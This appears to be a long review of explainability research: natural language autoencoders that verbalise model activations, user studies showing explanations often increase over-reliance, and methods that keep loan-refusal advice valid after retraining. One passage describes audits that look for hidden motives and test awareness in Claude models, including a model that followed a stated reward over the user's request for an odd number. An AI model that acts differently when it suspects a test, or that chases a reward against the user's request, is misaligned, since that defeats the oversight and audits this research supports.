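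An NLA might produce this description of the lender's model: "Loan application with debt above income. The model is refusing because the debt is too high." The reconstructor may need only the first sentence to rebuild the activation. If we changed the second to "The model is refusing because the applicant is young", the rebuilt activation might hardly change. If it did change, the score would depend on how far the new words had shifted it, whether or not age had played any part in the refusal. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) made a similar point with a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

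Denamganaï (2026) tested this on a small open model in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The test checked which of two descriptions the reconstructor turned into an activation closer to the original. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A language model then altered one claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original description beat the altered one only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing. On average, a false claim in nearly the same words increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a true paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees.

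The experiment is small, with 35 conversations in the main comparison, and it covers only claims about the text. Denamganaï also assumes that the original descriptions are true. Since NLAs often invent details, some of his comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. The 60% result is still consistent with an earlier finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims.

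Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also already acknowledged that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They treat its descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means, as they did when they found the faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld accept that this works for ordinary faults. They object that it fails for hidden motives and unspoken suspicions, which are the main reason for building the tool, because there is no independent record to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did show that signs of test awareness tended to become rarer when they made the tests more realistic, but an internal state that merely registered how artificial a prompt looked would behave the same way.

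The editing experiments are harder to dismiss. In one, the user asked for an odd number but the prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. They still recommend the procedure for checking individual claims, by editing a claim, steering the model with the difference and seeing whether it behaves as expected if the claim is true.

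The extra training by Bazzani and Mossing comes closest to a technical answer to the criticism, but it rewards only claims that a judge can check against the text. The criticism seems right about the reconstruction score. It applies less to a description that somebody has since tested.

### Who can use these accounts

At present, the main users are the companies that build the models. Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.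 Monitoring with NLAs takes a lot of computation, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Outside researchers can study open models using the code, trained NLAs and online demonstration that Anthropic has released. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of its original model. A lender that adapted an open model to its own loans might then be able to use an existing NLA, and its auditors could search the NLA's descriptions for signs of age or nationality. A lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations.

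The refused applicant would get little from an NLA's description, and shouldn't have to rely on the model's own reasons either. But the lender can test those reasons. If the stated reason is the debt, the lender can lower it to 10,000 euros, leave everything else unchanged, and submit both versions of the application 20 times each, because the answers may vary. If the model refuses all 20 originals but approves 19 of the altered copies, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the lower debt would very probably have led to approval, provided that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the refusal.

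## Testing whether readers understand and decide better

A lender can make sure that every statement in a refusal letter is true, but it has to test the letter on readers to find out whether it helps them. Researchers who run such tests measure four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, feel that they understand the model, can predict what it will do, and make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

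### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Whether readers like an explanation is the easiest thing to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people rated several kinds of charts, including SHAP charts, for qualities such as usefulness, completeness and accuracy. Beginners in machine learning tended to give higher ratings than experts, who were more likely to find details missing, so a high rating may mean only that the reader couldn't tell what had been left out.

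People's ratings of their own understanding can be far from accurate. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 people a dashboard that showed how fairly a job-matching program treated different groups. Half worked in human resources and half were looking for jobs. Participants rated their own understanding and took a test of nine questions, six of them open-ended. The median score was 43%, and the correlation between ratings and scores was only 0.26. People already familiar with fairness measures felt that they understood more but didn't score significantly higher. Still, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the program disadvantaged most. Test scores didn't predict who would name it correctly, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-treated groups so prominently that participants could identify them without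 understanding the fairness measures.

In forward simulation, a stricter test of understanding, readers predict the model's output for a new case. The lender could ask the refused applicant (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3) whether an income of 40,000 euros would have raised the score. Someone who had seen a Shapley value of −5 for income might well answer yes, but the score would stay at 0. When the output is a number, researchers measure the simulation error |m − u|, where m is the model's output and u is the reader's guess.

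To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need cases with known answers and a comparison group that sees the model's prediction without the explanation. If the comparison group sees neither, researchers can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation helped.

### Over-reliance in numbers

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Suppose loan officers review 100 past applications, and the model's advice is correct for 80 of them. Some officers see only the advice, and others also see an explanation.

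| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

The explanation seems to make no difference to accuracy, but it raised the number of wrong recommendations that officers accepted from 10 to 14. This would matter more with a worse model. If the advice were correct for only 60 applications and the officers accepted correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would make 74 correct decisions without the explanation and 69 with it.

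An experiment that used only correct advice would show acceptance rising from 90% to 95%, and the explanation would count as a success. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from this kind of test and acknowledges that the test included no incorrect advice.

The table also doesn't show what the officers would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed asking people for their own answer before they see the model's advice, and calculating two rates, both of which would ideally be 100%. The first is the share of people who switch to the correct answer when they were wrong and the model was right. The second is the share who keep their correct answer when the model was wrong.

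### Clear models and convincing explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that a readable model could make errors harder to catch. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features.

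People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at forward simulation. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have reduced their errors. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't.

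People who saw the formula probably did worse because they had too much information. In the last experiment, this disadvantage almost disappeared among participants who read a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout. People who saw a formula also corrected its errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first.

Even trained professionals can misread explanations. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used SHAP charts and charts from an interpretable model. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the charts too much.

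In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in every earlier study that had reported a benefit from explanations, the model alone did better than the people it was helping. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the model would therefore have looked helpful. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people judged 51% of reviews correctly on their own and 75% with an explained model, but the model alone judged 87% correctly.

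Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the model and people were about equally accurate. In two tasks, people judged whether a review was positive, and in the third they answered questions from a law-school entrance test. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

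On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could see these errors without help, and the researchers suspect that noticing them made people wary. Participants also rated explanations written by a person as more useful than automatic ones, but did not make better decisions with them.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a biased model. 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, and about half of them saw heat maps on chest X-rays along with the model's predictions. Without the model, clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or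 by 9.1 with heat maps, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The maps made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians still failed to recover most of the lost accuracy. The biased predictions caused most or all of the harm, and the explanations failed to prevent it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) mentions only the 9.1-point fall in accuracy, which could give the impression that the explanations caused it.

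### Positive results and pooled evidence

The strongest evidence for heat maps comes from visual inspection. In 2024, Senoner and colleagues had factory workers look for defects in electronic products and radiologists look for lung lesions in X-rays. Heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, compared with predictions alone. Truss and colleagues count this among the few studies that tested explanations on experts doing real tasks.

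Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier experiments in 2022 and found that people performed better with explained AI than with no AI, but not significantly better than people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations. In 2024, a larger analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

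Medical reviews are more mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but rated only eight of all the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps wasn't statistically significant.

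Counting positive studies gives a small trial as much weight as a large one, and it groups together studies that compared different things. The pooled analyses are better evidence about the average effect, which seems to be close to zero. But an average near zero can hide benefits on some tasks and harm on others.

### Recent trials with clinicians

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of explanations written in dermatologists' own terms. The system named the features that suggested melanoma and marked where they were. Accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain predictions to 82.7% with explanations; 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images with plain predictions first and the same images with explanations later, so practice may account for some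 of the gain.

Individual differences were also large in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, where clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. Some participants did better with explanations and others did worse. Those who improved were more likely to say that the explanations had helped, so people's opinions about an explanation can be informative. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by accepting its estimate unchanged.

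*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports a more favourable result for early diabetic eye disease. The model drew up to 12 boxes around the parts of an image that contributed most to its answer, so doctors could look directly for signs of damage. However, only six ophthalmologists took part, and three were among the paper's authors.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* was a much larger study, with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments. GPT-4 gave them a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. According to Truss and colleagues' summary, the reasoning improved performance compared with the standard output. A radiologist can compare each step with the patient's scan and history, even if the steps don't describe how GPT-4 reached its answer.

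Citations also let readers check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answers with sources. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

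The two rates proposed by Schemmer and colleagues reveal a problem behind this improvement:

| | Physician thought a source supported the answer | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Looking for support was sensible, because the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But wrong answers were very persuasive when a source seemed to support them. The experiment doesn't show that the citations caused this, since nobody saw the answers without them and questions with misleading sources may have been harder anyway.

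### Loan decisions and lay readers

Two experiments from 2025 used loan applications. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided whether to grant eight loans after a practice session. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: three similar applicants, Shapley values, a rule, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The model's predictions were sometimes wrong. Shapley values didn't improve participants' accuracy, but counterfactuals did, although participants found them harder to understand. A lender that chose explanations by asking people which were clearest might therefore have rejected the most effective type.

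*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of charts with a chat interface that let people ask why the model made its prediction or what would happen if a figure changed. The chat interface led to better understanding and more trust. But participants relied too much on the model with either interface, and even more when a language model ran the chat. Both experiments recruited members of the public. Loan officers, who have more experience and more to lose from a bad decision, might behave differently.

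Experiments on other tasks have had similar results for lay readers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, so the researchers could measure the explanation's effect separately. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 64.8% before the explanation and 62.0% after it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both times.

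In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations improved decisions slightly. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

An explanation can sometimes help lay readers reject the answer it supports. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people reading radiology reports. On some tasks, the readers and the AI were both wrong at first, and the explanation for the AI's wrong answer led readers to the right one. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the report.

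### What separates successes from failures

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer, and much of the evidence fits this. A factory worker whose heat map highlights a solder joint can look at the joint to check whether it is broken. A loan officer who learns that debt had a Shapley value of −37.5 can confirm the amount of the debt, but the value describes the model, and the officer can't tell from the application whether this borrower would have repaid.

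The clinicians with the biased model had a different difficulty. To benefit from a heat map that highlighted bone, they had to recognise that the model was using the wrong evidence, discount its prediction and make the diagnosis themselves. The map helped only with the first step. Explaining the individual case rather than a general pattern may make checking easier. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations pointing to features of the X-ray at hand improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples.

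Expertise has less consistent effects. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts are also more prone to over-reliance, because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Both findings can be true, because people who accept more advice from a model that is usually right will improve on average but will also accept more of its errors. Among the 76 dermatologists, years of experience were not clearly related to how much they benefited.

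Even readers who could check an answer may decide that it isn't worth the effort. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. An explanation that took as much work as solving the maze didn't help. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 409 participants described how they had used the AI. Only 17 mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning, and another 29 mentioned using the highlighted words to read faster.

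Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this approach cognitive forcing and contrasts it with relying on explanations to reveal when a system is unreliable. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues made people wait for the AI's answer, request it or commit to their own answer first. Participants over-relied on the AI less than when they were simply shown explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A lender could require officers to record a provisional decision before seeing the model's score, although they might dislike the extra work. Marusich and colleagues found that persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

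### Few tests on people, and simulated readers

Most research on explanations doesn't test them on people. In 2025, Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128, or 0.7%, reported some kind of study with people. They searched by keyword, so they probably missed some. In 2023, Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences and found that about one in five included an evaluation with users.

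Studies with people cost money and take time, so researchers have begun to use language models as simulated readers. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability, meaning how far an explanation helps a reader take the right next step. The model responded in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and produced 17,252 sets of ratings. On a seven-point scale, clarity averaged 5.70 but actionability only 2.89. SHAP scored highest on faithfulness and DiCE on actionability.

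The researchers then asked 48 people to rate explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. They compared the people's average ratings with GPT-5.4's on eight qualities for each of four explanations, which gave 32 pairs. The correlation was fairly high, at 0.69, but some of it may reflect agreement that explanations in general are clearer than they are actionable, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two explanations.

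Agreement between people and GPT-5.4 varied widely by quality. They ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity but in almost the reverse order for actionability, with a correlation of −0.89. A correlation based on four explanations is very uncertain, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge. Still, actionability probably matters most to a refused borrower, and these results provide no evidence that a simulated reader can judge it.

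The simulated roles are also doubtful. GPT-5.4 generally gave the lowest ratings when it played an end user, whereas Abarca and colleagues found that beginners tended to give higher ratings than experts. The comparison with 48 people didn't test the roles separately. GPT-5.4's ratings for faithfulness were also almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test. This is unsurprising, since it was given the explanations but couldn't run the models they described.

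Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using simulated readers to screen many explanations before a study with people. A lender could use one to find confusing sentences in a draft letter. But the researchers compared only ratings, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a language model can predict which borrowers will misunderstand the letter or which loan officers will accept a wrong recommendation.

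## Advice that fails after the model is retrained

Suppose the refused applicant (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3) reads that a debt of 10,000 euros would have led to approval, pays off 30,000 euros with an inheritance and applies again a month later. Under the original formula, the new application scores exactly 30. But the lender has since retrained the network, which means that it has fitted the weights again on newer data. They have moved from 10 and 5 to 8 and 6:

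New score = 8·max(0, I − D) + 6·max(0, Y − D)

The applicant now scores 8 · 2 + 6 · 2 = 28, and the lender refuses again. Other routes to approval fare differently:

| What the applicant does | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts debt to 10,000 euros | 30 | 28 |
| Cuts debt to 5,000 euros | 37.5 | 35 |
| Raises income to 70,000 euros | 30 | 24 |
| Reaches ten years in the job | 30 | 36 |
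| Stays in the job and pays off 10,000 euros a year for two years and three months | 30 | 31 |

The letter was true when the lender sent it. Cutting the debt to 5,000 euros would have been safe, but the applicant would have had to pay off another 5,000 euros. The last two routes still work because the new model gives more weight to years in the job, which the applicant could not have foreseen. They also take years, and the lender would probably retrain the model several more times before the applicant finished.

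Researchers use the word recourse for changes a person can make to get a better decision next time. One early definition, quoted in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), is the ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model". But *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that lenders routinely retrain their credit models, perhaps because of a recession or because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a more demanding idea of recourse, from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, under which people should be able to reverse a decision across a range of circumstances. Advice that works only until the model is retrained falls short of that standard.

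### The chance that advice survives

Nobody knows the future model, so researchers define the validity of advice after a model change as a probability:

V(x′) = Pr[f(x′) ≥ 30], with f drawn from Q

Here x′ is the application after the recommended change, f is a possible future model, and Q specifies which future models are possible and how likely each one is.

Suppose the lender expects the first weight to fall between 8 and 12 and the second between 4 and 6, with every value equally likely and the two weights independent.

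| Debt after repayment | Amount repaid | Chance of approval by the future model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros | 30,000 euros | 50% |
| 7,500 euros | 32,500 euros | 89% |
| 5,000 euros | 35,000 euros | 100% |

Raising income to 70,000 euros or reaching ten years in the job also gives a 50% chance of approval after the model is retrained. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops at the border between refusal and approval. If retraining is equally likely to move that border in either direction, the advice will fail half the time.

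Reducing debt further helps here because less debt never lowers the score, but other models may not work this way. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who stayed longer to be safe could overshoot that range.

### Ways to build in a margin

ROAR, a method that Upadhyay and colleagues published in 2021, prepares for the worst change within a limit. If θ₀ stands for the current weights and α is the limit, it looks for the x′ that solves

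min over x′ of max over θ within α of θ₀: loss(f_θ(x′)) + λ · cost(x, x′)

The loss is high when the altered model would refuse x′, and λ sets how much the applicant's effort counts. In the loan example, the worst weights in the expected range are 8 and 4. With these weights, the score is 12 · (3 − D), which reaches 30 at D = 0.5, so the advice is to cut the debt to 5,000 euros. For a deep network, ROAR applies this calculation to a LIME formula fitted near the applicant, and the advice can fail if the formula matches the network poorly.

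The advice also depends on how the lender measures the change in the weights. If each weight can fall by up to 2, the worst case is weights of 8 and 3, and the applicant must reduce the debt to about 2,700 euros. If the two weights can fall by only 2 in total, reducing the debt to about 6,900 euros is enough.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compared these two limits on German consumer loans and American small-business loans. It measured a "price" that combines the loss under the worst model with the cost of the applicant's change. For logistic regression, limiting the change in each weight separately made the price 14% to 210% higher than limiting the total change. For neural networks, it made the price at least 19 times as high. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a network has thousands of weights and moving all of them allows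 much more change than moving one.

Kyaw and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the best advice for models such as logistic regression. When the total change to the weights is limited, the worst change falls entirely on one weight, so with d inputs the algorithm has to check only 2d altered models. They state the result for other distance measures too, but the argument seems to work only for a limit on the total, because under straight-line distance the worst change generally spreads over several weights.

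RobX, from 2022, tests advice using only the current network. It makes many slightly altered copies of the recommended application, runs them through the network, and subtracts the standard deviation of the approval probabilities from their average. If the result is below a threshold, it moves the advice towards a real approved case that meets the threshold. The reasoning is that retraining is less likely to reverse a decision when all the nearby cases get the same one.

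Applicants could use this kind of information too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* calls a counterfactual stable if it lies strictly inside a region, defined by a range of values for each input, where the model approves everyone. A debt of 5,000 euros is stable, but one of exactly 10,000 euros isn't, because the lender would refuse the applicant at 10,100 euros. The proposed card for loan applicants would report whether the advice is stable, but only for the current model.

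Some methods certify advice against limited changes to the model's weights. RNCE replaces every weight with a range and checks that even the lowest possible output leads to approval. APΔS instead tests random changes to the weights. In one configuration, it accepts advice only if the advice survives 1,378 changes in a row. If more than 0.5% of the allowed changes would break the advice, the advice would pass this test only about once in 1,000 attempts.

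BetaRCE uses retrained models, for example ones trained on random resamples of the data. Unanimous approval from 32 such models is fairly strong evidence that the advice will still work after retraining. If only 90% of possible models would approve, all 32 would do so about 3% of the time.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also start from a sample of retrained models, 40 in their experiments. They average the approval probabilities these models give each past case, then train a generator to learn what real cases look like at each level of agreement. The lender can then set the minimum agreement it wants without retraining anything. On home-equity credit data, raising the minimum from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of new models that accepted the advice from 92.9% to 97.7%, but it also made the recommended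 changes 48% larger. The method offers no protection if the lender's model changes in a way unlike anything in the sample.

### Six methods and eight kinds of change

Each method's developers had chosen which model changes to test it on, so their results weren't comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, gave six robust methods and two ordinary ones the same test in September. They used four datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit, and trained five networks on each. Every method produced advice for the same refused cases, and the researchers then tested that advice, unchanged, on 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each kind of change.

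| Kind of change | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Training on a random resample of the same data | 4.9% |
| Making the network wider, narrower, deeper or shallower | 4.7% |
| Starting from new random weights | 4.6% |
| Flipping 1% to 10% of the recorded outcomes | 3.7% |
| Changing the training settings | 3.1% |
| Adding new cases | 2.2% |
| Deleting 1% to 10% of the cases | 1.9% |
| Changing the weights slightly at random | 1.0% |

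RNCE and APΔS certify that their advice stays valid under small changes to the weights, the kind of change that alters the fewest predictions. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the advice from APΔS stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained on the same data from a new random start, and 16% after a change in the network's size.

APΔS did much better on the home-equity data, where an average of 95% of its advice still worked across all eight kinds of change. This is probably because it allowed for a wider range of weight changes there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the range by briefly updating each network on spare cases and measuring how far its weights moved. The largest movement was nearly 0.05 with the 829 spare home-equity cases, but no more than 0.008 with the 57 for breast cancer. Widening the range doesn't always work. When the researchers based it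 on fully retrained networks in a small trial on breast cancer and diabetes, APΔS found no advice for anyone.

The next table gives averages over all eight kinds of change. A method loses points if it finds no advice or if its advice fails even on the original network. The size of a change is averaged across all inputs, with each input's change measured in units of that input's typical spread.

| Method | Protection | Home-equity advice that still works | Size of change | Breast cancer advice that still works |
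|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | None | 52.0% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| Nearest favourable case | None | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
| RBR | Worst shift in the data near the border | 65.2% | 0.49 | 77.1% |
| ROAR | Worst bounded change | 86.2% | 0.48 | 94.6% |
| APΔS | Random weight changes | 93.8% | 0.36 | 53.1% |
| BetaRCE | Sample of retrained models | 97.7% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | Ranges of weights | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
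| RobX, moderate threshold | Stability nearby | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict threshold | Stability nearby | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% |

On the home-equity data, the standard method's advice still worked after retraining about half the time, much as in the loan example. The most reliable methods required about twice as much change, which could mean another year of saving for a borrower.

Advice that required more change wasn't always safer. Moving to the nearest favourable case took almost as much effort as following BetaRCE's advice but worked less often. RobX's strict threshold required 43% more change than the moderate one, with no measurable benefit. A threshold can also be too low. Kostrzewa and colleagues, in their study of agreement between models, used RobX with the lowest threshold that worked on the current model. Only 79% of its home-equity advice survived a hard test on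 models trained on different people. A lender that says it uses RobX should therefore also disclose the threshold.

RNCE's certificate covers only very small weight changes, but its good results extend well beyond them. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that another way of retraining could invalidate much of the same advice. Their benchmark also does not account for whether people can make the recommended changes or how long those changes take.

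### Repairing old advice

All the altered networks in that benchmark learned from the same four datasets, so none had to adapt to a recession or a new kind of borrower. Concept drift, a change over time in how inputs relate to the outcome, can change a model much more. Many years in a job might stop protecting people from default if whole industries close. A margin meant for one retraining may not be enough for several.

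Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, therefore propose storing each person's original case and advice, and repairing the advice as the model changes. After every ten new cases, a program checks the stored advice. If the current model would now approve the original case, the person no longer needs advice and the program closes the record. Otherwise, it repairs any advice that the model would refuse or would approve with a probability below 60%:

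x′ ← x′ + 0.05 · (2û + r̂) / ‖2û + r̂‖

The arrow r̂ points from the advice back to the person's original case, which keeps the recommended change from growing more than necessary. The arrow û points towards approval and has twice the weight. One version of the method finds û with a local linear formula similar to LIME's, and another points û towards recent cases that turned out well and that the model also approves.

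The researchers tested this on three artificial data streams, using logistic regression and a decision tree that updates itself. The initial advice came from RobX, so it already had a safety margin.

| Stream | Unrepaired advice that still worked at the end | Repaired advice that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating border | 29% to 35% | 97% to 100% |
| Sine | 71% to 75% | 95% to 100% |
| SEA | 99% to 100% | 100% |

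On the rotating border, the repaired advice required about twice as much change as the nearest new advice would have. The method allows this because it is also designed to make the advice resemble recent favourable cases. With the tree model, 200 rounds of repairs took less than three seconds, while running RobX once at the end took more than eight.

These are early results. Each stream had only 2,000 new cases and a few inputs, and the drift was gradual. Kostrzewa and colleagues didn't test real data or neural networks.

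The larger problem for borrowers is that repairing the advice changes what they have to do. After the retraining in the loan example, the debt target would fall from 10,000 to about 8,600 euros. An applicant who was still saving could adjust, but one who had already paid off 30,000 euros and applied would be refused again and given the new target. The formula also pulls the advice towards the original application, regardless of the applicant's progress since. The lender could make clearer use of the stored records by writing to people whose original applications the new model would approve.

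### Advice that undermines itself

Sometimes the advice itself changes the model. Suppose the lender has records of 100 people with low debts, 90 of whom repaid their loans. It then advises refused applicants to reduce their debts, and 100 of them get relatives to take over the debts on paper. Only 50 of them repay their loans. In the next training data, 140 of 200 people with low debts have repaid, or 70%. If the lender requires a repayment rate of 80%, the retrained model will refuse everyone with low debts, including people who never owed much. If the 100 applicants had really paid off their debts and become as reliable as the others, the rate would have stayed at 90%.

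König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when advice fails after a model is retrained. Their main example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree is a cause of being qualified, because studying for it makes people better programmers. GitHub activity is an effect, since good programmers tend to produce it, and people can fake it with tools that post code every day. If many applicants faked it, the activity would stop predicting skill and the retrained model would no longer use it. Applicants who had followed advice to increase their GitHub activity would then get no credit for it.

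The researchers compared three ways to choose advice:

- An ordinary counterfactual is the cheapest change that makes the model approve.
- Causal recourse is the cheapest action that will probably make the model approve, allowing for how a change in one input affects others.
- Improvement-focused recourse is the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified.

Of the three methods, only improvement-focused advice requires a real improvement. The team tested all three in five artificial settings and on college admissions data, retraining the model each time on a mixture of old cases and people who had followed the advice. With the college data, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for the other two methods. With improvement-focused advice, it didn't fall in any setting. These results show how badly ordinary advice can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often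 it does, because the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes.

Advice to change something that helps cause the outcome can fail too. In another of their examples, the company invites people who are at least 50% likely to be qualified. Of 80 past applicants, 40 have a degree, and 22 of those 40 (55%) are qualified. The model refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, which in this example means they don't work well on their own. Twenty of them follow the advice and get a degree, which helps, but only about four become qualified. The new data then contain 60 people with degrees, of whom about 26 (43%) are qualified, so the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree.

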